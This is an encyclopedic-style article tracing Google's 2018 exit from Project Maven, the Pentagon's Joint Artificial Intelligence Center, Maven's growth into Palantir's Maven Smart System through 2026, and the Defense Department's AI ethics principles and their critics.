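# The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the tech industry after Google left Project Maven

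## Google's exit from Project Maven and the founding of the JAIC

The US Department of Defense founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to speed the military's adoption of artificial intelligence (AI). That same month, after thousands of its employees had protested, Google told its staff that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. The JAIC needed companies like Google and engineers like the protesters, because most expertise in modern AI was outside both the government and the traditional arms industry. Its leaders spent much of the next four years trying to win them over, until another Pentagon office absorbed the center in February 2022.

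### What Maven did with drone video

Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven in April 2017 under the formal name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. He placed it under the Under Secretary for Intelligence, the senior Pentagon official for military intelligence. In his founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work limited the team's first task to supplying software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts, for use in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS).

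The military was recording far more video than its people could watch. In an article about the project for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gregory Allen (2017) described analysts who counted cars or people and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or PowerPoint slide. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output, and nobody ever looked at most of the data.

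Maven used neural networks, programs that learn to recognize things from labeled examples. By December 2017, people had labeled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January so that the software could handle different altitudes, camera angles and resolutions. Engineers trained the networks on clusters of graphics processors, which the team built from scratch because the Pentagon's ordinary computing systems were practically useless for the job. Analysts tried early versions and reported problems. The military began using the first algorithms on missions against ISIS in early December, a little over six months after the project received its funding.

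Maven's software was not very good at first. When the military first used it in Afghanistan, it could not identify women in full-length burqas because its training data had included none. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who directed Maven, gave this example in a 2020 talk to a Stanford class, according to a write-up by Steve Blank, who taught the class.

Project Maven's software would find a truck or a person in footage and alert an analyst, who would then decide about "targeting or other next steps," according to Defense One's *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon's New AI Center*. Marine Col. Drew Cukor, who led the team under Jack Shanahan, said in 2017 that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon," according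 to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

According to Blank, Jack Shanahan said Maven brought in commercial firms because the military's laboratories did excellent research but had nothing ready to field. Advisers, including some from the Pentagon's own Silicon Valley office (later named the Defense Innovation Unit), pointed out to him that YouTube took in enormous amounts of video every day and that industry had already solved much of his problem. In a 2021 podcast for ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, Shanahan also said that the Pentagon could not compete with Google, Microsoft or Amazon for experts with doctorates in machine learning. Maven had four Silicon Valley startups under contract within four months, and Google about two months later.

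### The contract and the protest

Google quietly signed on to Project Maven in September 2017 as a partner of ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The terms barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues in an email that the subject was "red meat to the media."

Accounts of the contract's value differ. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a company meeting that it was "only" for $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published higher figures from September 2017. In those emails, Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She also wrote that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept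 took this to be revenue that Google expected, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's planned spending on all of Maven, of which Google would have had a share. Black also tied the deal to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, where a contract worth $10 billion over ten years was on offer.

The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. Google replied that the military would use its technology for "non-offensive uses only," Global News reported. But by early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war," according to The New York Times. They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The signatories, who included dozens of senior engineers, eventually numbered almost 4,000. The Los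 Angeles Times put the total workforce of Google's parent company at 85,000, so just under 5 percent had signed. About a dozen employees resigned in May, Fortune (2018) reported.

On June 1, Greene told employees that Google would not seek to renew the contract. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the existing contract would expire at the end of 2019, but The Intercept later gave the date as March 2019, which fits an 18-month deal signed in September 2017. Google stayed for the full term. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) told customers that the company "honors its contracts" and was working with the Pentagon to complete its obligations.

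She published that post on June 7, the day Google released its AI principles. The company promised not to build AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose or use is to cause or "directly facilitate" injury to people. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group that had campaigned against the contract, called the principles "wholly insufficient" and wanted independent oversight.

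Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose," according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

### Two readings of the same software

Pentagon officials thought the protesters had misunderstood Maven. In November 2019, Jack Shanahan said that it was never "a weapons project" and that its purpose was to let computers detect objects from above, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. People familiar with the partly classified program told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, that the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes. Robert Work argued that Maven could save lives by preventing strikes that would have killed bystanders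 and by helping to kill terrorists before they attacked.

The objectors focused on what happens after the alert. In their letter, quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they rejected building technology to assist military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes." A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that when colleagues heard "drones," they thought of automatic target recognition and then quickly of targeted killing. Peter Asaro, in a statement supporting the employees, asked whether Google should put its engineers and computing power into programs that advance autonomous weapons.

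Some of the best evidence for the objectors comes from the project's supporters. Cukor said in 2017 that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects." Allen, who called Maven's success "frankly incredible," considered the stakes low when software merely counts cars. But he pointed out that drone surveillance can also help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and the military may lawfully attack a person who is.

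Both sides were broadly right about the facts. The software didn't choose targets, but analysts could use its alerts when choosing them. The two sides disagreed about how much responsibility an engineer bears for a decision that someone else makes later. Google's principles don't settle this, since a detector that helps an analyst find a truck may or may not "directly facilitate" an attack on it. Asaro's charge about autonomous weapons is harder to support from what Maven did in 2018, because it was a worry about where the work would lead.

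### The memo of June 28

Google's withdrawal caused frustration, distress and some anger inside the Pentagon. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," said an internal memo sent to roughly 50 defense officials on June 28, 2018, in a passage published by the Center for Public Integrity. The memo warned that the United States would not compete effectively with its adversaries unless the Defense Department won the "hearts and minds" of its key supporters.

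Google's exit alarmed Pentagon officials because they feared losing AI specialists. Maven itself was small, having cost about $70 million in 2017 out of a Pentagon budget of some $600 billion, and more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Google's part. Chris Lynch, who ran a Pentagon unit that recruited technologists for short tours in government, said that the military would go ahead with AI in any case, but that less capable people would build a worse product, and that the mistakes could put soldiers in danger. Joshua Marcuse, the executive director of a Pentagon advisory board, said that China can conscript its experts, while American ones "have to choose to work with us."

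### The new center and its director

Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor as deputy secretary of defense, signed the order to create the JAIC on June 27, one day before that memo. He put the center under Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer. According to the order, as quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), the center's overall goal was to accelerate the delivery of AI, scale its impact across the department and synchronize the department's AI activities.

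The JAIC would build resources for every service to use, such as shared data, software tools and standards. It would also run National Mission Initiatives, large AI projects on problems that several services shared. Deasy had 30 days to propose the first of these initiatives and 90 days to start them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The services and agencies had to coordinate with him on any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year.

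The JAIC's main role was to coordinate. In December 2018 Deasy assured a House subcommittee that it would not control the execution or funding of the services' own projects (Deasy, 2018, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*). Jack Shanahan later recalled that the center began with no staff, money or offices. It had little power to compel anyone inside or outside the Pentagon, and Deasy listed "bonds of trust with AI leaders in industry and academia" among the things it needed to succeed. Earlier in December, he had told representatives of nearly 400 companies that the JAIC was open for business.

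He named four early initiatives:

- analysis of surveillance imagery, which was to include Maven's work (though Maven in the end stayed under other management);
- prediction of equipment failures, beginning with the Army's H-60 helicopters;
- disaster relief, for events such as wildfires and hurricanes;
- detection of intruders in the military's computer networks.

The Pentagon chose Jack Shanahan to run the center, not to be confused with Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary who had ordered its creation. In March 2019 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had held the post for a little over two months (Jack Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). In the ITIF podcast, he said the department chose him because it wanted a military officer who could deal with the services' generals and admirals, and because he had two years of experience with Maven. That experience was also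 a drawback, because he now had to court Silicon Valley after directing the program that Google's employees had rejected. His appointment suggests that the Pentagon's leaders regarded Maven as a success to repeat, whatever they thought of its publicity.

### Whether the protest caused the JAIC

The Center for Public Integrity described the JAIC as one of two steps the Pentagon took to soften opposition among AI engineers. The other was a review of AI ethics by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board.

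The proposal for a central AI organization came before Project Maven existed, so the dates don't fit the claim that the Google protest gave rise to the JAIC. The Defense Innovation Board called for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research in October 2016, according to an account of the JAIC's origins by GovAI, a research institute. The board's members adopted the proposal unanimously on January 9, 2017, according to its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017).

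The Pentagon then took more than a year to act. On April 12, 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told a House committee that he was looking at a joint office to pull the department's AI work together. The next day Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, announced plans for the center, and *Pentagon to establish Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (Doubleday, 2018) already used its eventual name. The Google protest letter had been public for about a week by then, but Google's decision was still seven weeks away. Griffin's staff were also preparing a report that Congress had requested on the office, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon launching joint office focused on artificial intelligence* (2018). The motives officials gave that month were that they had counted 592 projects with some AI in them and were worried about China's investments, as Military Times' *Pentagon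 developing artificial intelligence center* (2018) reported. Neither motive involved Google. The order came in June, and Work complained that it had taken so long.

The case for some influence rests on how the Pentagon presented the center. In the first paragraph of his order, Patrick Shanahan called for a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety." Breaking Defense's reporter had no doubt that he was thinking of the Maven dispute, which is a reasonable guess. The Center for Public Integrity likewise saw the early emphasis on disaster relief as good politics, and Deasy praised that project to Congress as inspiring and beneficial to society, but it was only one of four initiatives. The first National Mission Initiative named in Patrick Shanahan's order was Project Maven itself, which is a strange choice if the center was meant to placate Maven's critics.

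## How Project Maven continued outside the JAIC

When the Pentagon founded the JAIC, it planned to move Project Maven into the new center. In his order of June 27, 2018, Patrick Shanahan wrote that the program "will be transitioned to the JAIC," as quoted by Covington. Two days later, Military Times (2018) reported that the center would take over the program. The JAIC never took over Maven, which stayed with the Pentagon's intelligence officials until 2022. By then, another office had absorbed the JAIC.

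### The transfer that did not happen

Officials still intended to make the transfer in December 2018, when Deasy told a House subcommittee that Maven's efforts "will be included" in Perception, the JAIC's initiative for analyzing surveillance imagery. In March 2019, Jack Shanahan told senators that Maven's efforts "are included here." He may have meant only that the JAIC was coordinating Maven's work, as it did with all large AI projects.

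By June 2020 the Pentagon had evidently dropped the plan. That month Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, wanted Maven for his own service and was discussing it with the office of the Under Secretary for Intelligence, according to AviationPros' *Roper Pushes Moving Project Maven To Air Force* (2020). An organization chart from the JAIC (2021) doesn't show Maven.

The Pentagon does not appear to have said why it kept Project Maven outside the JAIC. One plausible reason is that the JAIC began with no staff or money, while Maven had working contracts and users in the field. When officials later planned a different move for Maven, they worried that putting a "startup-like program" into a large organization could harm what it delivered. The Pentagon may also have wanted to keep a controversial program away from an office that was seeking Silicon Valley's cooperation, although the JAIC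 initially worked with Maven openly enough to organize the Pentagon's December 2018 event for AI companies with it and the Army Research Laboratory.

### Oversight and contracts

Sources differ on which office held Maven, partly because overseeing the program and administering its contracts were separate jobs. Most of the evidence suggests that the Under Secretary for Intelligence oversaw the program. Work placed the team in the Under Secretary's office in 2017, Jack Shanahan ran it from there, and Roper asked that office for it. Cameron Stanley, who led Maven from late 2021, also worked there, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

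The exception is Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*, an undated article that is probably from 2020 or 2021. It described a plan to transfer ownership of Maven to the Under Secretary for Intelligence from Washington Headquarters Services, an agency that provides administrative support to Pentagon offices. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. The most likely explanation is that the under secretary's office directed the program while Washington Headquarters Services handled some of its administration. The main contractor, ECS Federal, had contracts with both.

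The Army also handled much of Maven's contracting. In January 2022, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* examined how the Army Contracting Command, the Army Research Laboratory and Maven's own team had monitored the contractors. The three had successfully monitored four contracts and one cooperative agreement, MeriTalk reported, but Maven's team had failed to document its procedures. Maven still had no permanent home nearly five years after its founding, and the inspector general told the team to formalize the procedures so that they would still work after the project moved to a "mission owner," according to C4ISRNet.

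### Who did the work after Google

Google had worked on Maven as a partner of ECS Federal, so its departure left the main contract in place. ECS stayed on as the main support contractor. It won three contracts from 2017 onward, worth more than $364 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government. Google's sales team had expected its share of the first deal to be worth $15 million.

In early 2019, as Google's Maven contract was running out, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over Google's part. The new company would do some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, which provided rented computing power without Google's AI products. Walker added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. He didn't explain which parts of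 Maven would run on Google's machines or how Google would be paid.

Google therefore stopped building software for Maven but was willing to keep supplying computers for it. The company could argue that renting out a server is different from training a detector. This argument would not have satisfied all of its critics, since Peter Asaro had objected in his statement to the use of Google's computing power as well as its engineers.

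Palantir, which makes software for combining and analyzing data, became the company most closely tied to Maven. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) reported that Palantir developed a system for the project. This became the Maven Smart System, and the Army was already testing a version at an exercise in 2020.

### What a separate office could promise

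Maven and the JAIC were separate offices, but they shared software. Deasy and Jack Shanahan told Congress that the JAIC's disaster-relief project was already applying Maven's tools to wildfires and hurricanes. A program that finds trucks in aerial video can be adapted to find fires or flooded roads. The JAIC also drew on the methods Maven had developed for buying AI, testing it and judging how it performed in operations.

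This sharing was deliberate, since each of the JAIC's early projects was also supposed to add to its shared data and tools. Deasy said the disaster-relief work could advance common tools "for the benefit of many DoD missions." Some of those missions were plainly about combat by September 2021, when the JAIC's chart included a branch for "Joint C2, Maneuver, Fires," or command and control, the movement of forces, and the use of weapons against targets.

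Because Maven was separate from the JAIC, a company that wanted no part in targeting could help the JAIC predict helicopter failures without signing a Maven contract or having its engineers improve Maven's detectors. That might have been enough for employees whose objection was to doing such work themselves.

Keeping Maven separate from the JAIC couldn't guarantee that a company's code for the JAIC would stay out of targeting, because the JAIC existed partly to spread useful code around the military. A company that wanted that limit would have had to write it into its contract. Deasy and Jack Shanahan presented Maven to Congress as the model for the JAIC and did not offer the separation as a safeguard. Pentagon leaders could also reorganize the two programs whenever they liked.

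### The Air Force's bid and the split of 2022

Roper said in June 2020 that he wanted to make Maven "an operational reality day-to-day." According to an undated Inside Defense report, the Air Force was also working with the JAIC on a plan to use the service's cloud and software systems to achieve Maven's original goals and provide AI to all the military departments. If that had worked, the JAIC would have taken on Maven's job through the Air Force, but the Air Force did not get Maven.

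In February 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC. Two months later, the Biden administration proposed new managers for Maven. Officials first described the change as a full transfer to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. It soon became a split, as DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven’s future management* explained:

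- the NGA would take the work on imagery and location data by the start of the 2023 fiscal year, in October 2022;
- the CDAO would develop everything else until other organizations were ready to take it over, by fiscal 2025;
- the Under Secretary for Intelligence would oversee the work after the transfer.

Even then, it was unclear who would be responsible for governing the AI and spreading it through the military. When the reporter asked the CDAO and the NGA, both referred her to the under secretary's office, which didn't reply. The transfer of the CDAO's share was also late. In October 2022 its deputy chief, Margaret Palmieri, said this was because Congress had not passed a full budget, which left the move without funding, according to Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*.

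Part of Maven was now moving to the JAIC's successor, more than four years after Patrick Shanahan's order. Jack Shanahan, who had retired in 2020, thought the move was extremely important. He told DefenseScoop that if it failed, people might come to see Maven as one more isolated project.

He also said that later versions of the software could tell an adult from a child and detect whether a person was carrying a weapon. Judging whether someone is armed is much closer to targeting than counting cars is. After a roadside bombing, he said, analysts could use the software to trace a vehicle's movements over the previous 24 hours.

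Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reported that the NGA's part of Project Maven became a program of record on November 7, 2023. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget, which makes it about as permanent as a Pentagon program can be.

### The Maven Smart System in 2026

Today "Maven" usually means Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, rather than the NGA's program. The platform combines data from many sensors and intelligence sources on a shared map. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to supply the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

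Use of the system has grown quickly since then. By March 2026 every combatant command had it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

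On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September and to move its administration from the NGA to the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The contracts were to go under an existing Army agreement, so one office would again run Maven while another handled purchasing.

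Stanley, the former Maven lead, now heads the CDAO. In a public demonstration that March, he turned an object on the screen into a "detection" with three clicks and sent it into a workflow. The system then helped the user compare courses of action and find the best asset to "prosecute a target." The user could choose an option and act on it without changing systems. DefenseScoop wrote that this can cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes or less. Stanley later said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The figure doesn't show how many of the strikes depended on Maven or how accurate they were.

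A former senior defense official complained that people who watched the demonstration concluded that AI was running the war, which it wasn't. But a former official told DefenseScoop that the military could, in theory, start "doing targeting off of it" rather than using it to suggest targets for people to review, and called that "a big deal."

The people who objected to Maven in 2018 were largely right about where the work would lead. Maven only alerted analysts then, but users of the platform that now has its name can go from detection to choosing a weapon. People still make that choice, so Maven has not become the autonomous weapon that Asaro feared, and there is no sign that Palantir's product contains Google's code. But an engineer who agreed in 2018 to help only with detection would have been working on the first stage of a targeting system.

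In the fall of 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence." The office, which succeeded the JAIC, now holds the Maven Smart System, much as the 2018 order had intended the JAIC to hold Maven itself. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven program and the office's website no longer named anyone below Stanley and his deputy.

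## Ethics and disaster relief as ways to win trust and recruits

While Maven continued under intelligence officials, the Pentagon tried to persuade AI specialists that they could work for the military with a clear conscience. Joshua Marcuse, the Defense Innovation Board's executive director, told the Center for Public Integrity in 2018 that since the Pentagon could not conscript these specialists, it had to offer "a meaningful, verifiable commitment" that they could work with it and feel confident that they were "the good guys." He said this meant accepting "some constraints" on what the department would do.

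But he did not expect the Board to change the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. That policy allows AI in any weapon as long as commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," which it does not define. If a computer could start a deadly attack with a weapon, three senior officials must review the weapon before the Pentagon buys it. When Marcuse spoke, no weapon had gone through that review.

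### The Defense Innovation Board's review

In July 2018, the month after Google's announcement, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose AI principles. The Board planned three rounds of meetings, each with a closed discussion among invited experts and a session where anyone could comment. It held them at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019, according to the supporting document for the Board's *AI Principles*. It had to cancel the public session at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the required notices. At Stanford, so many experts wanted to attend that the Board split the closed discussion in two.

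The Board chose its guests partly for their differing "levels of support (or lack thereof)" for the department. They included Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, came from the industry. The only Google employee on the published list of participants was an associate product manager. However, some people asked the Board to withhold their names, and two of Google's policy staff gave separate interviews. The Board noted that the participants did not necessarily endorse the result.

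The critics spoke before the Board began drafting. The draft then went to outside reviewers and to more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians, who "cross-examined" it for problems it might cause in operations. The Board also tested the principles in a classified session against intelligence about how AI might appear in war. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) describes the process as 15 months of "private deliberation and public meetings."

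The Board presented its proposals at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. That day, Board member Michael McQuade said that both the systems' users and the public needed clarity about how the department should use AI, C4ISRNet reported.

### The five principles

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles on February 24, 2020, for combat and non-combat uses alike. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* sets out what each one requires:

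- Responsible: personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel must understand how a system works and how engineers developed it, and auditors must be able to examine its methods, data sources and documentation.
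- Reliable: each system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers must design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department must be able to switch off any that misbehave.

The Pentagon made the Board's text firmer by changing "should" to "will," but it also narrowed some of the commitments. The Board had wanted people to remain responsible for the development, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, and the adopted version omits "outcomes." The Board had also asked the department to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people, while the Pentagon promised only to minimize bias and did not mention harm. The loss of "outcomes" matters more, because Google's protesters had worried most about what would happen after their software was used.

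None of the five principles rules out any particular use of AI, whereas Google's own principles had excluded weapons. In its main report, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that it had designed the principles neither to gloss over contentious issues nor to restrict the department's capabilities. Much of what the principles require is good engineering, such as testing systems and letting operators shut them down, which could prevent real harm. But the principles gave engineers who did not want to help build weapons no assurance that the Pentagon would keep their work out of them.

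The Board also made twelve recommendations, several of them for the JAIC. It wanted the center to sort the military's uses of AI by risk, so that mature, low-risk software could move quickly and the rest would get more scrutiny. It also wanted the JAIC to check whether the department was following the principles. The Board proposed a senior committee under the deputy secretary to oversee all the Pentagon's AI projects.

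### The ethicist and the ethics team

Jack Shanahan had already told reporters on August 30, 2019, that the JAIC would hire "someone who has a deep background in ethics" to work with the department's lawyers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The Pentagon is looking for an AI ethicist*. He called the post a top priority and said he could not have imagined it two years earlier.

The JAIC hired Alka Patel, a lawyer who had been senior counsel at the Bank of New York Mellon, had run a center on risk and regulation at Carnegie Mellon, and had recently been a research intern at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020). The JAIC's spokesman, Arlo Abrahamson, did not say whether she was the promised ethicist. He said that Shanahan had meant to hire a team and that this "was always the intent." That is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's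 remark to reporters in August about filling one position with "an ethicist." Shanahan himself told an audience that he had "followed through" on the promise, as MeriTalk's *JAIC Hires Alka Patel to Lead AI Ethics* reported.

Lindsey Sheppard, a defense researcher whom the Board had interviewed, thought a team made more sense, because finding all the necessary expertise in one person was "looking for a unicorn." She was waiting to see whether the new hires would have any influence or end up sidelined in the bureaucracy.

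In its first year the team mostly trained people and wrote guidance. It trained 15 JAIC staff as "Responsible AI Champions," according to the center's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. It created a model card, a standard record of a model's purpose and how engineers trained it, and tested the card on one project. It also worked on methods for assessing possible harms and set up a department-wide committee of about 50 people that met monthly.

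The Pentagon never publicly described the team as having the power to approve a system, order changes to it or stop it. Patel planned to give central direction but let the services decide how to carry it out, and she said the department still had to consider procedures for escalating disputes. The JAIC had no control over the services' own projects. Within the center, she could presumably take an objection to the director, who could act on it. Weapons faced separate formal checks. Pentagon rules required a legal review of any weapon the department intended to buy, as the Defense Innovation Board noted, and the 2012 policy added the review by three senior officials for weapons that could attack without a person's decision.

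Leishman (2021) reported that Patel left in October 2021 after 20 months. The Pentagon advertised her job but would not say whether anyone was doing it in the meantime, according to Nextgov's *DOD Searches for a Responsible AI Lead as the Conflict Landscape Evolves* (2021).

### The principles in contracts

By July 2020 the JAIC was writing the ethics principles into its contracts, including one worth up to $800 million for warfighting software. The principles were not yet legally binding, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains 'Overwhelming Support' From Tech Firms* (2020). The JAIC was also changing its requests for proposals so that companies would learn of the principles before bidding.

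A contract can require a supplier to document its data or test its software if it is specific enough. But these clauses commit the supplier to the Pentagon, whereas Marcuse had described a promise from the Pentagon to the people it wanted to attract. The clauses would give a supplier's engineers no say over how the military used their work, and no obvious way to check.

### Disaster relief

FedScoop reported that the JAIC's first two pilot projects were disaster relief and predicting equipment failures. The JAIC wanted software that would speed up searching a disaster area, deciding where to send help and carrying out rescues. By August 2019 it was working on wildfires and floods.

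Officials spoke openly about the project's appeal. Brendan McCord, one of the main architects of the Pentagon's AI strategy, told a technical conference in October 2018 that "our goal is to save lives." In March 2019 Jack Shanahan told senators that one of the project's most important benefits was its life-saving mission. He said it could bring in local governments, charities and allies, and that it offered "a unique opportunity to combine DoD efforts with industry and academia."

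He also said the JAIC chose early projects that would produce results quickly and prove that its way of working was sound. Disaster relief met both criteria, partly because Maven's video software was already available. But the military only supports other agencies in a domestic disaster, so wildfires would have been an odd first project if the JAIC had considered military need alone. The JAIC probably chose it early partly because it appealed to outsiders.

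Disaster relief was a poor guide to what the JAIC would do next. In the same testimony, Shanahan told senators that the center was planning a large project for fiscal year 2020 on operations against major powers. By August he was calling this work "maneuver and fires." It included developing targets, controlling swarms of autonomous systems and shortening the time between detecting a target and shooting at it. In July 2020 Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's acting director, said that the center was spending more on warfighting than on all its other initiatives combined. An engineer who joined in 2019 to map wildfires could have expected the shift toward combat, because Shanahan had announced the plan in public.

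### Whether the aim was to win people over

Marcuse said openly that the Pentagon needed an ethical commitment to attract experts. But when Shanahan announced the ethicist position in August 2019, he said there had been no "backlash" and that Google's exit from Maven had nothing to do with the need for an ethicist.

There were other reasons for the post. Congress had told the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI work to help develop ethical and legal policies for it. The JAIC was also about to start projects that involved weapons. By contrast, Shanahan said, ethical questions had not come up every day in Maven, because people were still checking what the software detected.

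Even so, his denial is not very convincing. The dispute with Google was the most prominent event in military AI during the two years in which he came to see the need for an ethicist. At the same briefing, he said he hoped more transparency would reassure companies. Six months later, when the Pentagon adopted the principles, he said that if Maven had started with them and been open about its purpose, "maybe we would have had a different outcome," according to AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020). PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported that he also said the principles were helping to regain the industry's support.

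The Board's supporting document gives public trust and closer collaboration with the private sector as two of the reasons for having the principles. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) described them as partly a way to reassure the public, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence* reported that officials hoped the principles would attract companies that did not usually work with the military.

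Some officials may have seen the ethics review as a step toward wider acceptance of AI in weapons, as well as a way to attract recruits. Before the Maven dispute, according to the Center for Public Integrity, the Trump administration had been discussing whether to tell the military's weapons engineers more clearly that the 2012 policy did not ban autonomy. The dispute halted that discussion, and the department's leaders decided to seek the Board's support first.

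The ethics work could have been sincere even if the Pentagon also wanted it to attract skeptical engineers, since a commitment it meant to keep would have served that purpose better than an empty one.

### The public-relations objection

Suchman, who had taken part in the Board's discussions, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project." She pointed out that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The same word in the 2012 policy had already confused Pentagon officials.

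Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose, since specific restrictions could become outdated and handcuff soldiers. That is a good reason to keep technical standards out of a statement of ethics, because testing methods change every year, but a weaker reason to leave out limits on use. A rule that a person must approve every strike would not become outdated when the software improved, though commanders might later find it too restrictive.

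Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said that even if the Pentagon built a system ethically and exactly to specification, the public would not know how the military was going to use it: "There's really just no guarantee." He blamed this partly on distrust of the administration then in office, but the point holds more generally, because a reliable and traceable detector works as well in an unlawful strike as in a lawful one. Lin still saw some value in ethics work. He wanted the Pentagon to state its red lines, and he thought any information would be better than what the public had.

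Shanahan agreed that the department should explain itself better. He favored international talks on norms but opposed outright bans because the technology was still immature. He also thought that much of the opposition rested on "grave misperceptions," according to Nextgov's *DOD AI chief*. He said some people imagined that the Pentagon had a free-willed artificial intelligence in a basement, ready to roam the battlefield. His remarks did not address the Google employees' letter, which was about surveillance and lethal outcomes.

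Mulchandani was more specific in 2020. He said that the department could not touch surveillance data on US citizens, that the JAIC was not investing in facial recognition, and that none of its products were "right now" going to be autonomous weapons, although many would go into weapons systems. These statements were closer to the constraints Marcuse had promised, but the last two described what the JAIC was doing at the time, and a later director could change that.

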